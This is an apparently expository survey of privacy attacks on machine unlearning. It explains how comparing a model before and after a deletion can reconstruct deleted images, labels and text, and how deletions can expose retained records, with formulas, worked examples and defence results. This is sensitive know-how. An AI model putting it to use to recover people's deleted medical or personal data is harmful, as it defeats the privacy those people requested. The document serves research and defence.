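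The researchers also attacked image classifiers trained on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). Some of these models worked directly on the pixels, while others first converted each image into 4,096 numbers using a fixed random formula. For the second kind, the attacker had to recover those numbers and then search for an image that would produce them. In every case the reconstructions were closer to the deleted images than either guess. Their advantage over the guesses was largest for the colour photographs, perhaps because digits and clothing appear on plain backgrounds, which make even a wrong picture score well. The classifiers were unsophisticated, and the best one for colour photographs was right about half the time.

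All the models in these experiments were either linear or linear on top of a fixed conversion of the inputs. Developers often build models of the second kind by keeping a large pretrained network fixed and training only its last layer on their own data. The last layer is then a linear model whose features are the outputs of the fixed layers. An attacker can recover those outputs for a deleted record and then try to reconstruct the original image or document from them.

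### Learning the private totals by probing

Some systems let an attacker measure C instead of guessing it. *Client-Side Probing of Deleted Ridge Statistics in Federated Unlearning* (Quan and Montana, 2026) studies a design in which many participants share a fixed network and jointly train only its last layer. The server stores C and s as running totals. Participants send it amounts to add or subtract, and it returns the updated weights after every change. Deletion is exact because the server subtracts the deleted record's contribution.

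A participant can submit changes of known size and see how the weights change. In the four-record example, adding 1 to the first entry of s would move the weights by (0.2, −0.3), and adding 1 to the second would move them by (−0.3, 0.7). These four numbers form the inverse of C, so inverting that matrix gives C. The participant does this before and after a deletion, and the difference between the two estimates is exactly what the deleted record contributed to C.

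Quan and Montana simulated this on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, with a network that converts each image into 512 numbers. Each response shows how the weights for ten classes moved, so the attacker needs at least 52 responses to determine a table with 512 rows. Using random probes, the attack always failed with 51 responses and always succeeded with 52. Using probes designed to be as informative as possible, it identified the labels of all 200 deleted images and recovered their features with an average error of less than one part in a million. The attacker could also undo the deletion by sending the recovered contribution back to the server.

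The designed probes were about 300,000 times larger than nearly all honest updates in the digits test, so a server could easily spot them. Probes made from the attacker's own images mostly looked ordinary and still recovered every label. But when the server rounded the weights it returned from about 16 significant digits to about 7, these probes identified only 10% of deleted digits, the same as guessing, and 37% of deleted photographs. The rounding did not change any of the model's 10,000 test predictions. It was still not a dependable safeguard, because the designed probes identified 92 of 100 digits and all 100 photographs despite it.

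The simulated server did not check whether participants owned the records they submitted or had submitted them before. The attack also needs a period when nobody else changes the totals, and a busy system might never have one.

### Neural networks and approximate unlearning

Full retraining hides more about the deleted record in neural networks than in linear regression, because the difference between two trained networks mixes the effect of the deletion with random variation in training. The curvature table also becomes unmanageable, with a trillion cells for a network with a million parameters.

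Approximate unlearning can remove much of this protection, because it starts from the old network and makes a small adjustment. In *Learn What You Want to Unlearn*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested a method that calculates the deleted image's gradient, multiplies it by a constant and adds it to the weights. Anyone who subtracts the old weights from the new ones gets the gradient multiplied by the constant, without estimating C or H. Their attacker is a company that hosts the model for its developer and so receives both versions.

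To turn the gradient back into a picture, the attacker starts with random pixels, computes the gradient they would produce, and adjusts them until the two gradients point in the same direction. A penalty on sharp differences between neighbouring pixels keeps the picture smooth. The attacker compares directions because the constant is unknown, so gradients of (3, 4) and (0.003, 0.004) could come from the same image. Gradients in a fully trained model are also close to zero, which makes their sizes a poor guide (*UnlearnShield*, 2026).

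Hu and colleagues trained networks on 80% of each image collection, trained them further on the other 20%, which represented a developer's private data, and then deleted one private image. After approximate unlearning, the attack recovered pictures in which the main object was recognisable. It also produced faithful copies of chest X-rays and accurate numbers from German credit records. After full retraining, the pictures were poor, except that some were recognisable when the private dataset had only 2 to 16 images. More passes over the private data made recovery harder, probably because each pass adds randomness.

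This evidence suggests that the usual ranking of unlearning methods reverses when an attacker holds both versions of a neural network. Adjusting the model takes less computation than retraining it but leaks more information.

Many approximate methods also train briefly on the retained records to protect accuracy, which obscures the deleted record's gradient. *WARP* (2025) includes an attack for this case. It discards the parts of the change that look like the retained records' gradients and keeps those that were active in the original model. This filtering improved reconstruction across several models and datasets. In federated learning, a participant usually carries out the unlearning over several rounds, and the signal from the deleted data weakens with each one. *DRAUN* (2025) describes how a malicious server can attack in that setting without knowing which unlearning method the participant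 used.

A later benchmark complicates the finding that retraining protects networks. In *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran several reconstruction attacks on a small image network after retraining it without the deleted images. The table shows the average cosine similarity between reconstructed and deleted images. The attacks on both versions of the network are Hu and colleagues' method, which uses the parameters, and a 2025 method that uses the outputs.

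| Images | Parameters, original model only | Parameters, both versions | Outputs, original model only | Outputs, both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Faces | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.97 |

Having both versions of the model helped a great deal in every row. The scores are hard to reconcile with the poor pictures that Hu and colleagues got from retrained networks. The measure may explain part of the gap, since a blurred picture can score highly if its light and dark areas are in the right places. The experiments may also differ in the amount of training data and the number of passes. Until someone repeats the comparison with the same set-up, a developer should not assume that retraining a small network hides a deleted image. For language models, *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025) reports that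 attackers can extract deleted text even after exact unlearning.

### Rebuilding images from outputs

The attack on outputs has a set of similar images to learn from, which helps explain the outputs column. The column would otherwise be surprising, because an attacker with the parameters can calculate every output. *TAPE* (Wang, Liu and Tian, 2025) proposes the method as a way for users to check whether a provider has deleted their data. The user submits a few hundred of their own images to the model before and after the deletion and subtracts one set of outputs from the other. For CIFAR-10, this gives 2,500 numbers. A second network, trained on examples of how such differences relate to deleted images, then turns these numbers into a picture.

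To make the examples, the user imitates the deletion of each of their own images by shifting the original model's parameters along that image's gradient. This step requires a copy of the model, so query access alone is not enough. The user's images include the deleted ones, so the high scores show how well a person can confirm a deletion they requested, and a stranger would probably do worse.

### Leaked class labels

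A user with no access to a model's parameters can still sometimes work out what kind of data a provider deleted. Hu and colleagues created ten artificial images for each class, adjusting each one until the original model gave its class a probability above 99.9%. They then ran the same images through the unlearned model and guessed that the deleted data came from the class whose probability had fallen most. The original model had trained on about 50 private images from each of ten classes, so a random guess would be right one time in ten.

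When the provider deleted all the images of a class, the attack named the right class for all ten classes after approximate unlearning and for nine after retraining. When the provider deleted only five images of a class, the attack was still right for nine classes after approximate unlearning but for only three after retraining. Similar classes caused some confusion. For example, deleting aeroplanes also lowered the probabilities for birds, possibly because both often appear against the sky.

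Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning*, tried to work out which whole classes a provider had removed, using only the unlearned model. In face recognition, where each class may be one person, a missing class can show who asked for their data to be deleted. For each class, the attacker searches for an input that the model will confidently assign to it. The resulting images look like random noise, but the model is usually much less confident about the best image for a class it has forgotten. An attacker who has real examples of each class could instead test which classes the model fails to recognise.

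With access to the parameters, the attack was right about 98% of the time when one class was missing and about 90% when three were. With access only to outputs, it scored 77% and 75%. Because the score counts each class as a separate yes-or-no decision, an attacker who always says that no class is missing would score 90% when one class out of ten is missing and 70% when three are. These are better baselines than the 50% guessing rate the researchers use. Measured against them, the attack on outputs did worse than the baseline with one missing class and only slightly better with three. The attack on parameters is clearly informative in both cases, although its accuracy fell sharply on one dataset when more than four classes were missing.

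### Deleting several records at once

If a developer deletes several records before releasing a new model, the change reveals only a combination of them. For linear regression, the right-hand side of the formula becomes a sum, with one term for each deleted record:

C(b_old − b_new) = (y₁ − x₁·b_new) x₁ + (y₂ − x₂·b_new) x₂ + …

Suppose the four-record dataset also contained (5, 2), and the developer deleted it together with (3, 7). The new line again has slope 1 and intercept 0. Its error is 4 on (3, 7) and −3 on (5, 2), so the sum of each error times its record's (feature, 1) is 4 × (3, 1) − 3 × (5, 1) = (−3, 1). An attacker who expected a single deletion would conclude that the deleted record's feature was −3, a value that no record has.

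Experiments on images show the same effect, though the protection is incomplete. Hu and colleagues tried to recover 128 photographs that a developer had deleted together by approximate unlearning. They showed a handful of readable results, including a picture with a recognisable cat's eye, and found that recovery generally got harder as the number of deletions grew. Wang and colleagues reached a similarity of 0.97 for 20 deleted CIFAR-10 images, but they divided the change in the model among the images according to each one's gradient, which requires already having the images. Without this step, the quality of reconstruction dropped sharply. In Quan and Montana's attack, deletions made between the two sets of probes also appear only as a total.

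People who asked for deletion in the same batch can reconstruct each other's records more easily than strangers can. In the five-record example, the person behind (5, 2) knows their own record and the new weights, so they can calculate their own term, −3 × (5, 1) = (−15, −3). If they also have a good estimate of C, they can subtract this term from (−3, 1) and get (12, 4), which gives the other person's record, (3, 7).

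## Recovering deleted text from two versions of a language model

An attacker who rebuilds a deleted image from parameter changes can get every pixel slightly wrong and still have a recognisable picture. Text is less forgiving, because one wrong word can change a name or a diagnosis. But a language model gives a probability for every possible next word, so anyone with two versions of it can run the same sentence through both and see whether the deletion made the sentence less likely. (Models actually work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Word" covers both here.)

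### Phrases that an update made more likely

Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models*, trained one model on 20 million words of Reddit comments and another from scratch on the same comments plus 940 messages from a newsgroup about Middle East politics. The pair can also represent a deletion, because a developer who started with the second model, removed the newsgroup messages from its training data and retrained would end up with the first.

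To find phrases from the messages, the researchers gave each candidate phrase a score. For each word, they measured how much more probable it was under the model trained on the messages than under the other model, and divided that difference by its probability under the other model. The phrase's score was the sum of these results. A word whose probability rose from 2% to 30%, for example, added 0.28/0.02, or 14. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 10^20 possible five-word phrases, too many to check, so the search built phrases one word at a time and kept only the highest-scoring beginnings at each step.

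Starting from the word "Turkey", the search ranked "Turkey searched an American plane" second. The phrase appears six times in the messages and never in the Reddit comments. When the search used only the updated model, the phrase was not in the top 10,000, and it reached the top 100 only when the attacker supplied its first three words. Some phrases were much harder to find. "Israel sealed off the occupied lands" appears twice in the messages, and the attacker had to supply its first five words to bring it near the top, partly because "the" is about equally common in both sources.

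The researchers also planted invented phrases in the training data, such as "NASA used deadly carbon devices". They scored each phrase by adding up the rises in its words' probabilities without dividing, so a five-word phrase could score at most 5. They could recover a phrase made of rare words without any starting word, even when the planted text made up only a millionth of the data. Phrases that began with common words had to appear more often to be recovered.

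In one test, making a larger change at the same time did not hide a smaller one. The update also added as many ordinary Reddit comments as the original model had trained on, and the planted phrase's score stayed at 3.04. Chen and colleagues, however, had found that deleting records in groups weakened their attack on classifiers. The results may differ because ordinary comments hardly affect the probability of an unusual phrase, while a classifier's prediction for one record depends on many others like it.

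The search also produced phrases that nobody had written, such as "Arab governments invaded Turkey". An attacker with no background knowledge could therefore be fairly sure of the messages' topic but could not trust every phrase.

Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues found that training with differential privacy stopped the attack but made the small model they tested much less accurate. At ε = 5, its accuracy at predicting the next word fell from about 23% to 12%, and it mostly predicted very common words. Another defense, showing only the updated model's most likely next words, made the recovered phrases less specific to the private messages without changing the model.

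### Amplifying the difference

In *Unlearned but Not Forgotten*, Wu and colleagues describe an attack on exact unlearning in which the attacker knows how a deleted passage begins and wants to recover the rest. The original model may have partly memorised the passage, but its predictions also reflect everything else it learned. The unlearned model learned nearly all the same things but not the passage, so the attacker can use its predictions to cancel out what the two models share.

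Let p_old be the original model's probability for a next word, p_new the unlearned model's, and q the probability that a model of the deleted data alone would give. The attack assumes that the original model is a blend of the other two:

p_old ∝ p_new^(1−λ) · q^λ,

where λ is between 0 and 1 and grows with the amount of training on the deleted data. Taking logarithms, writing w for 1/λ and dropping a constant gives

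log q = log p_new + w(log p_old − log p_new).

If w is 1, this is just the original model. A larger w exaggerates whatever changed between the versions.

Suppose a deleted medical record begins "Ms Ahmed came to the clinic about her". If the attacker sets w to 2, the formula reduces to p_old² / p_new. The probabilities here are invented.

| Next word | Original model | Unlearned model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
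| back | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| asthma | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| quartz | 2 in a million | 1 in a trillion | 4.00 |

Each model alone gives the highest probability to "back", a common complaint. The score is higher for "asthma" than for "back" because the deletion made "asthma" much less likely. But it is higher still for "quartz", since a tiny probability can fall by a huge factor for no meaningful reason. The attack therefore discards any word whose probability under the original model is less than a hundred-thousandth of the top word's. The cut-off here is 4 in a million, which removes "quartz". The attacker adds "asthma" to the sentence and repeats the calculation for the next word.

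### Exact recovery after full retraining

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned two language models, Phi-1.5 and the larger Llama2-7B, on each of three datasets: BBC news articles (MUSE), questions and answers about fictional authors (TOFU), and biology papers (WMDP). To unlearn a random tenth of the data exactly, they fine-tuned the pretrained model again without that tenth. The attacker knew the first half of each deleted text, or the question in TOFU. The table shows how often the attack reproduced the rest word for word.

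| Data and model | Unlearned model only | Original model only | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE, Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| MUSE, Llama2-7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| TOFU, Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| TOFU, Llama2-7B | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| WMDP, Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| WMDP, Llama2-7B | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

Someone who has only the unlearned model can extract almost none of the deleted text, so the deletion worked against them. Someone who kept the original model could extract the texts in the third column even without a deletion. The deletion accounts for the increase from the third column to the fourth. On MUSE, the increase was 12.3 percentage points for Phi-1.5 but only 5.4 for Llama2-7B, which had memorised much more of the news text to begin with.

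The gain also shrank when the researchers trained Phi-1.5 for more passes over the data. The attack seems to help most with half-memorised text, where the right word is a close second, as "asthma" is in the example. If the original model already ranks the right word first, the attack has little to correct. Mixtral-8x7B, a larger model that the researchers fine-tuned lightly, had memorised very little of TOFU. It reproduced 1.8% of the deleted answers on its own, and the attack, which uses both versions of the model, reproduced 5.5%.

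A weak baseline does not explain the gain. On TOFU, a more elaborate attack on the original Phi-1.5 alone, which used half of the retained data to prepare its prompts, raised exact recovery only from 7.0% to 7.3%. The researchers chose the values of w that worked best on MUSE, which an attacker who does not know the answers cannot do. They used the same values on TOFU and WMDP, so the gains there are a fairer guide.

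Assuming that the attacker has the first half of a passage is generous, and the researchers also tested a more realistic case. They had another language model write 1,000 medical records, fine-tuned a model on them, and then removed 100 of the records from the model. The attacker knew only identifying details such as a patient's name, date of birth and date of visit. The exact recovery rate was 14% using the original model alone and 21% using both models. To make the model learn such long records, the researchers trained it for 11 passes over the data, compared with two or three in the main tests.

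Adding unrelated data to the retraining, up to ten times the amount deleted, reduced the attack's success only slightly. Adding enough noise to the training steps reduced it to about the level of an attack using only the original model, but the resulting model was barely better on the retained data than one that had never been fine-tuned.

The attack gained much less from approximate unlearning than from exact unlearning. On TOFU with Phi-1.5, it reached 7.0% with the original model alone, 12.0% with an exactly unlearned version as well, and between 7.3% and 9.0% when the second version came from one of six approximate methods. The approximate methods damaged the model, in some cases cutting its score on retained data by more than half, so the difference between the two versions reflected the damage as well as the deleted text.

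### Finding the deleted words in the embedding table

*Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that doesn't require the text's opening words, for models that classify text, for example as positive or negative. The attack adjusts a candidate text, guided by the change in the model's weights, much as attacks on image networks do. In the best cases it recovered deleted texts with more than 80% accuracy. The attacker must know the label of the deleted example, however. Text used to train a chatbot has no label, and without one the adjustments tend not to settle on readable text.

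*TRACE* (October 2026) describes an attack on text-generating models that needs neither labels nor opening words. The attack begins with the model's embedding table, which has one row of numbers for each word in the vocabulary. If a developer runs gradient ascent on a deleted text, the update changes the rows for words in that text and leaves the others unchanged. The attacker subtracts one version's table from the other's and lists the rows that changed. In a test on TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, this list contained every word from the deleted texts and no others. The list alone can be a disclosure, since an unusual surname and the name of a drug may be enough to reveal what someone wanted removed.

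To put the words in order, the attack uses perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a model. A perplexity of 4 means that predicting each word was on average as hard as choosing among four equally likely ones. The attack scores a candidate text by

(PPL_new − PPL_old) / PPL_old^A,

where PPL_old and PPL_new are its perplexities under the original and unlearned models. The top line is large if unlearning made the text much less probable. The bottom line penalises text that was already improbable before.

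If A is 2, a deleted sentence with a perplexity of 3 under the original model and 20 under the unlearned one scores (20 − 3)/3², or about 1.9. An ordinary sentence that goes from 3 to 3.3 scores about 0.03. A jumble of words that goes from 200 to 600 scores 0.01, although its perplexity rises by far the most. A increases with the length of the text because even genuine sentences often start with improbable words, and a strict penalty at that stage would discard them.

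The search starts from listed words that could begin a sentence, such as capitalized words, and extends them one listed word at a time. Without a further step, most of its candidates would be variations on the same high-scoring sentence. The attack therefore first keeps many beginnings and groups similar ones, continuing until the number of groups falls to about the number of texts the attacker is looking for. It then completes the beginnings one after another.

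### Results by model, batch and access

The researchers fine-tuned models for five passes over the data and then used six approximate methods to unlearn eight texts. The table shows the share of deleted MUSE sentences that the attack reproduced word for word, as a range across the six methods. The last column is for a version of the attack that uses the same list of changed words but ranks candidates only by their perplexity under the original model.

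| Model | Full attack | Ranking by the original model only |
|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) | 65–80% | 4–18% |
| StableLM (3 billion) | 63–84% | 33–46% |
| Llama2 (7 billion) | 93–96% | 14–38% |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 84–96% | 6–31% |
| Llama2 (13 billion) | 93–96% | 13–35% |

Each figure is an average over ten batches, or about 80 sentences. The larger models were more exposed, which the researchers attribute to their greater capacity to memorise. The version in the last column already benefits from the changed embeddings, so it overstates what someone with only the original model could do. Unlike Wu and colleagues' comparison, the table therefore doesn't show exactly how much the deletion added to the exposure, but the gap suggests it added a great deal.

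Approximate unlearning barely helped one attack but made the other very successful, perhaps partly because the deletions differed in size. Wu and colleagues removed 400 of TOFU's 4,000 answers and damaged the model, while the tests in *TRACE* mostly removed eight texts and chose the stopping point that brought the model closest to a retrained one. The later attack also exploits the sharp rise in the deleted text's perplexity that approximate methods create on purpose.

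The attack weakened slowly as more texts were deleted together. With Llama2-7B, the TOFU dataset and gradient ascent, exact recovery was 95% for batches of 8, 93% for 16, 89% for 32 and 71% for 128. A wider search can offset some of this decline. For batches of 32 news sentences under a different unlearning method, keeping three times as many candidate beginnings raised exact recovery from 87% to 93%. Processing a hundred requests together therefore gives a provider only modest protection, and the attacker mainly needs more computing time.

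These percentages count a deleted text as recovered if any of the attack's outputs matches it. False outputs do not lower them, even though the attack aimed for 12 distinct texts when the developer had deleted 8. In one batch of 32, the closest match for some of the sentences the attack missed was another deleted sentence. An attacker who did not know the deleted texts would have a list of mostly genuine sentences but could not be sure which ones were genuine. When the attack aimed for 8 texts instead of 12, exact recovery on Llama2-7B fell only from 95% to 92.5%.

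An attacker with the parameters recovers more of the deleted texts than one with only word probabilities. On TinyLlama, the first recovered 76% and the second 55% when the original model had trained for five passes over the data. The rates were 51% and 28% after four passes, and 84% and 58% after six. The fifth pass raised recovery about as much as access to the parameters did, and the sixth raised it much less.

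### Compression, noise and further training

Developers often compress a model before releasing it. Storing the unlearned Llama2-7B with 4-bit numbers left exact recovery at 95%. Pruning, which sets a share of the weights to zero, made the reconstructions less accurate. Their overlap, the share of each deleted text's words that the reconstruction contains in the right order, was 96% without pruning, 95% after pruning a tenth of the weights, 85% after three tenths and 64% after half. But heavy pruning also undid the unlearning. The deleted text's perplexity under the unlearned model fell from 16 to 5, so the model had again become good at predicting it.

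Adding noise during unlearning had a similar drawback. The noise changes every row of the embedding table, which hides the rows that matter, so the attacker picks out those that changed most. Small amounts of noise left the resulting list largely accurate. At the highest setting, the list filled with irrelevant words and the overlap on TinyLlama dropped from 88% to 41%, but the deleted text's perplexity also fell, from 20 to 16. This noise was not designed to give a differential privacy guarantee, so the test does not show how a formal method would perform.

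Another defence drops the smallest parts of each update. Even when the developer dropped 99% of them, the overlap was still 82%, and the unlearning had almost completely failed. Further training on up to 500 retained texts worked somewhat better. It changed more rows of the embedding table and made the list of candidate words longer, which reduced the attack's success without stopping it.

Full retraining protected the text far better than any of these methods. On MUSE after four training passes, with eight deleted sentences, the attack recovered 5% exactly, or about four sentences, compared with 51% after approximate unlearning. The original model's memorization could account for all of that 5%, since a version of the attack that ranks text using only the original model recovered between 4% and 18% from TinyLlama after one more pass.

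This is consistent with the 22.4% that Wu and colleagues recovered after full retraining, because their attacker already had half of each passage. After retraining, an attacker can use the difference between the models to finish a sentence, but can rarely recover one without already having part of it.

### When the embedding clue would vanish

The list of changed words depends on how the developer trains the model. *TRACE* and *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) both found that training leaves most of the embedding table unchanged. *Altair-Nidhogg*, a study of ways to merge fine-tuned models, found that 81% of the numbers in one model's embedding table were identical before and after fine-tuning, compared with 2% to 7% in the other parts it checked. That model outputs decisions rather than text, but it processes text in the same way.

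Some models, including the Qwen family, use the same table for reading words and for predicting them. Since every prediction compares all the words in the vocabulary, every row changes during unlearning. The rows for the deleted words still change most, so the attacker can keep the 6,000 rows that changed most. With that list, *TRACE* reports exact recovery of 65% to 71% on Qwen2.5-3B.

The clue disappears if the developer freezes the table and adjusts only the other layers. Some researchers already do this in ordinary fine-tuning, as in the experiments for *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026). Fine-tuning methods that train small add-on matrices, such as LoRA, also often leave the table unchanged. The attacker would then be in the same position as one with only word probabilities, who still recovered more than half of the sentences in the five-pass test. None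 of the defences tested in *TRACE* froze the table, although doing so would take the developer little effort.

A shortlist of candidate words can also come from the models' outputs. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the raw scores that a base model and its fine-tuned version give to each word, averages the differences over many texts, and ranks the words to show what the model learned from fine-tuning. The method is meant for inspecting models, and nobody seems to have tried it on a deletion, but the same ranking could give an attacker a shortlist when the embedding table reveals nothing.

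### What the attacks depend on

In the two recent attacks, the researchers fine-tuned an existing model on a small collection that contained the target text, training on each text between two and eleven times. The MUSE collection in *TRACE* has about 6,300 sentences. A company that adapts an open model to its own emails or patient notes might train it in much the same way. But these experiments give little evidence about text that appeared only once among the trillions of words in a large model's main training. The model may have memorised too little of that text for its deletion to leave a visible change. None of the researchers attacked a deployed service.

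The attacker also needs both versions of the model. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) describes such pairs as increasingly common, because developers publish the weights of a base model and its fine-tuned version but not the training data. Comparing those two versions reveals something about the whole fine-tuning set. A comparison can reveal a deletion only if the developer also releases a version made after the deletion request and someone has kept the earlier one.

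API access is harder to exploit than it first appears. Wu and colleagues suggest that an attacker could save the original model's word probabilities during an earlier extraction attempt and compare them with the new model's. But the saved probabilities follow the words that the original model chose. In the example, the attacker's records continue from "about her back", while the attack has moved on to "about her asthma" and needs the original model's probabilities after "asthma". Unless the attacker happened to save those too, the attack stops at the first word where it improves on the original model. It works through an API only if the provider keeps both versions running and returns probabilities for a wide choice of words, so withdrawing the old version stops new queries at once.

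## How one person's deletion exposes people who stayed

Most differencing attacks reveal something about the person who asked for deletion, but a deletion can also reveal the record of someone who stayed. Cohen and colleagues show this with a median, the middle value of a sorted list. Suppose ten people have the value 0, one person has an unknown value w between 0 and 1, and twelve people have the value 1. The median of these 23 values is the twelfth, which is 1. An attacker who owns one of the 1s then asks for its deletion, which leaves 22 values with w and 1 in the middle. A publisher who reports the lower middle value releases w itself. A publisher who averages the two releases (w + 1)/2, from which the attacker can calculate w.

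Before the deletion, the median was 1 whether w was 1/4 or 3/4, so the attacker could not tell which it was. The person with the value w made no deletion request and may not know that anyone left. The publisher did what exact unlearning requires, since w is the true median of the remaining records.

One objection is that an exact median always reveals somebody's value, with or without deletions. Cohen and colleagues accept this and give the extreme example of a program that publishes nothing while a dataset has at least 1,000 records and publishes every record once it has fewer. A single deletion could expose everyone, but the program would be at fault, so a convincing example has to start from a release that is safe.

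### A record that changes groups

The k-means method has the same problem as the median. It sorts records into k groups so that each record is in the group with the nearest average, and those averages are published. For five people with the values 0, 1, 5, 7 and 13, k-means with two groups puts 0, 1 and 5 together (average 2) and 7 and 13 together (average 10).

The attacker owns the 13 and has it deleted. The second group's average falls to 7, and the 5 is now closer to that than to the first group's average of 2, so it moves to the second group. The groups are now 0 and 1 (average 0.5) and 5 and 7 (average 6). The first group's total, which is its size times its average, has fallen from 3 × 2 = 6 to 2 × 0.5 = 1, so the person who moved has the value 5.

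This calculation uses the group sizes, which the publisher has not released. But the attacker can try each possible size for the first group and calculate how many people must have moved. In this example, only a size of three gives a whole number of people. Cohen and colleagues simulated the attack on two kinds of artificial data, with an attacker who deleted their own records one at a time. Several times during the simulation, exactly one record changed groups, and each time the attacker could calculate its value.

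### Deletions that work as questions

To answer the objection about unsafe releases, Cohen and colleagues constructed a task that a publisher can do once with differential privacy. Each record is a number from 1 to n. Suppose these are patient numbers, and each patient with a certain illness has added their own number once. The attacker has added many copies of every number. The publisher must report roughly how many patient numbers have a total number of copies that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. One record changes the answer by at most 1, so noise of about 1/ε is enough to protect that record.

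Suppose there are four patients, numbered 1 to 4. Patients 2 and 3 are ill, and the attacker has added 12 copies of each number. To find out how many of patients 1 and 2 are ill, the attacker deletes two copies of each of their numbers.

| Patient number | Ill | Copies before | Remainder before | Copies after | Remainder after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 12 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | Yes | 13 | 1 | 11 | 2 |
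| 3 | Yes | 13 | 1 | 13 | 1 |
| 4 | No | 12 | 0 | 12 | 0 |

Only an ill patient in the chosen group can now have a remainder of 2, so the publisher's new answer is the number of ill patients in that group, which is one in this case. The attacker then restores the original remainders by deleting one more copy of numbers 1 and 2, and chooses another group.

With 3n copies of each number, the attacker can ask n questions like this. Each answer contains noise, but a publisher who imitates retraining has to give a fresh and accurate answer after every deletion. A reconstruction attack can work from many noisy counts if their errors stay well below the square root of n. The attacker therefore learns almost the whole list of ill patients, none of whom deleted anything. Each answer is private on its own, but the protection weakens as answers accumulate, because n answers can use up to n times the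 privacy budget of one.

The construction adapts earlier work by Jain and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that some tasks are much harder to do privately repeatedly than once. Cohen and colleagues point out that the victims can be people who stayed. This first version requires an unrealistic number of records. With 1,000 patients, half of them ill, the attacker would have to add three million records to expose 500 patients.

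### Reducing the number of records the attacker needs

The attacker needs far fewer records if the questions are part of the task. In the second version, each record is either a patient number or a blank token, and the attacker owns all the tokens. The publisher has a fixed list of n questions about the patients and must answer the one that corresponds to the number of tokens remaining. As the attacker deletes tokens, the publisher answers the questions on the list one after another.

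Under differential privacy, the publisher can count the tokens only roughly, with a margin of error k of about 1/ε. The task therefore moves to the next question after every 3k deletions, to allow for this error. The attacker needs 3kn tokens in all, and this total now grows in proportion to the number of patients rather than its square.

In the third version, the publisher answers t questions at a time, which cuts the number of tokens to 3kn/t. With 1,000 questions and k = 10, the attacker would need 30,000 tokens if the publisher answered questions one at a time and 300 if it answered them in batches of 100. Larger batches need more noise, and the attack fails if there is too much. The batches can still grow almost as fast as n, so the number of tokens can grow as slowly as one likes.

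The resulting theorem covers every algorithm that does this task accurately after each deletion. A publisher can do the task once with strong differential privacy, but if it repeats the task as people leave, an attacker with a slowly growing number of records can reconstruct almost all the others. That number can still be large in practice. The noise formulas in the proof suggest that at ε = 0.5, with a δ of one in a million and a 10% chance of an inaccurate answer, the attacker would need well over 30,000 records. That is a tiny share of a dataset of 100 million records, but more than three times the size of a dataset of 10,000.

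Cohen and colleagues designed the task for the proof, and nobody has an obvious reason to publish statistics this way. The theorem shows that a definition of unlearning that full retraining satisfies cannot guarantee the safety of retained records, however well a developer retrains the model. It does not show that an ordinary classifier would leak those records. The researchers add that many existing algorithms may still be safe, and they propose a separate definition that protects retained records.

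Checking each release separately would not solve the problem either. Suppose a program publishes a random string of bits, 0110. After someone leaves, it picks one of the remaining records, 1010, and flips the published bits wherever that record has a 1, which gives 1100. Each string on its own is random, but comparing the two reveals the record of someone who stayed. Cohen and colleagues call this example somewhat artificial, but it rules out any definition that considers only one release at a time.

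### Comparing a classifier's confidence before and after

In *Dual-View Inference Attack*, Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for leaks about retained records in ordinary image classifiers. Their attacker is a user who asks a provider to delete some records and queries the model before and after, perhaps on the pretext of checking that the deletion worked. The attacker wants to know whether another photograph is still in the training data.

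A network that has memorised a photograph tends to stay confident about it after retraining. Its confidence about photographs it never trained on changes more. The attack therefore scores each photograph by the change in the probability of its correct label:

Δ = p_new − p_old.

This score lies between −1 and 1, while a bell curve has no limits, so the attacker rescales the score to log((1 + Δ)/(1 − Δ)). As in U-LiRA, the attacker fits two bell curves to results from imitation models, here one for retained photographs and one for unseen ones. If the retained curve is higher at a photograph's score (a likelihood ratio above 1), the attacker concludes that the photograph is in the training data.

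Suppose the retained curve centres on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the unseen curve centres on −0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.4. A photograph that goes from 99% to 98% has a rescaled score of −0.02, where the retained curve is about seven times as high as the unseen curve. One that goes from 70% to 45% scores −0.51, far outside the retained curve. The attack needs few imitation models because it uses the same two curves for every photograph. Xue and colleagues trained four original models and 16 unlearned versions of each.

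They tested two kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers. In the main tests they deleted 5% of the training data, retrained from scratch, and ran the attack on 500 retained and 500 unseen photographs. The table compares the attack's accuracy with that of the same kind of test using one model's confidence. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Images and network | Original model only | Retrained model only | Both versions |
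|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ALLCNN | 82.2% | 83.3% | 91.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 84.2% | 85.8% | 93.9% |
| SVHN, ALLCNN | 68.7% | 69.6% | 82.2% |
| SVHN, ResNet18 | 70.0% | 70.2% | 82.1% |

The second version scored 8 to 13 percentage points above the better single-model result. The attack also beat earlier membership inference attacks, including several designed to find deleted records. It was weaker after approximate unlearning, which changes the model's answers about retained records more than retraining does.

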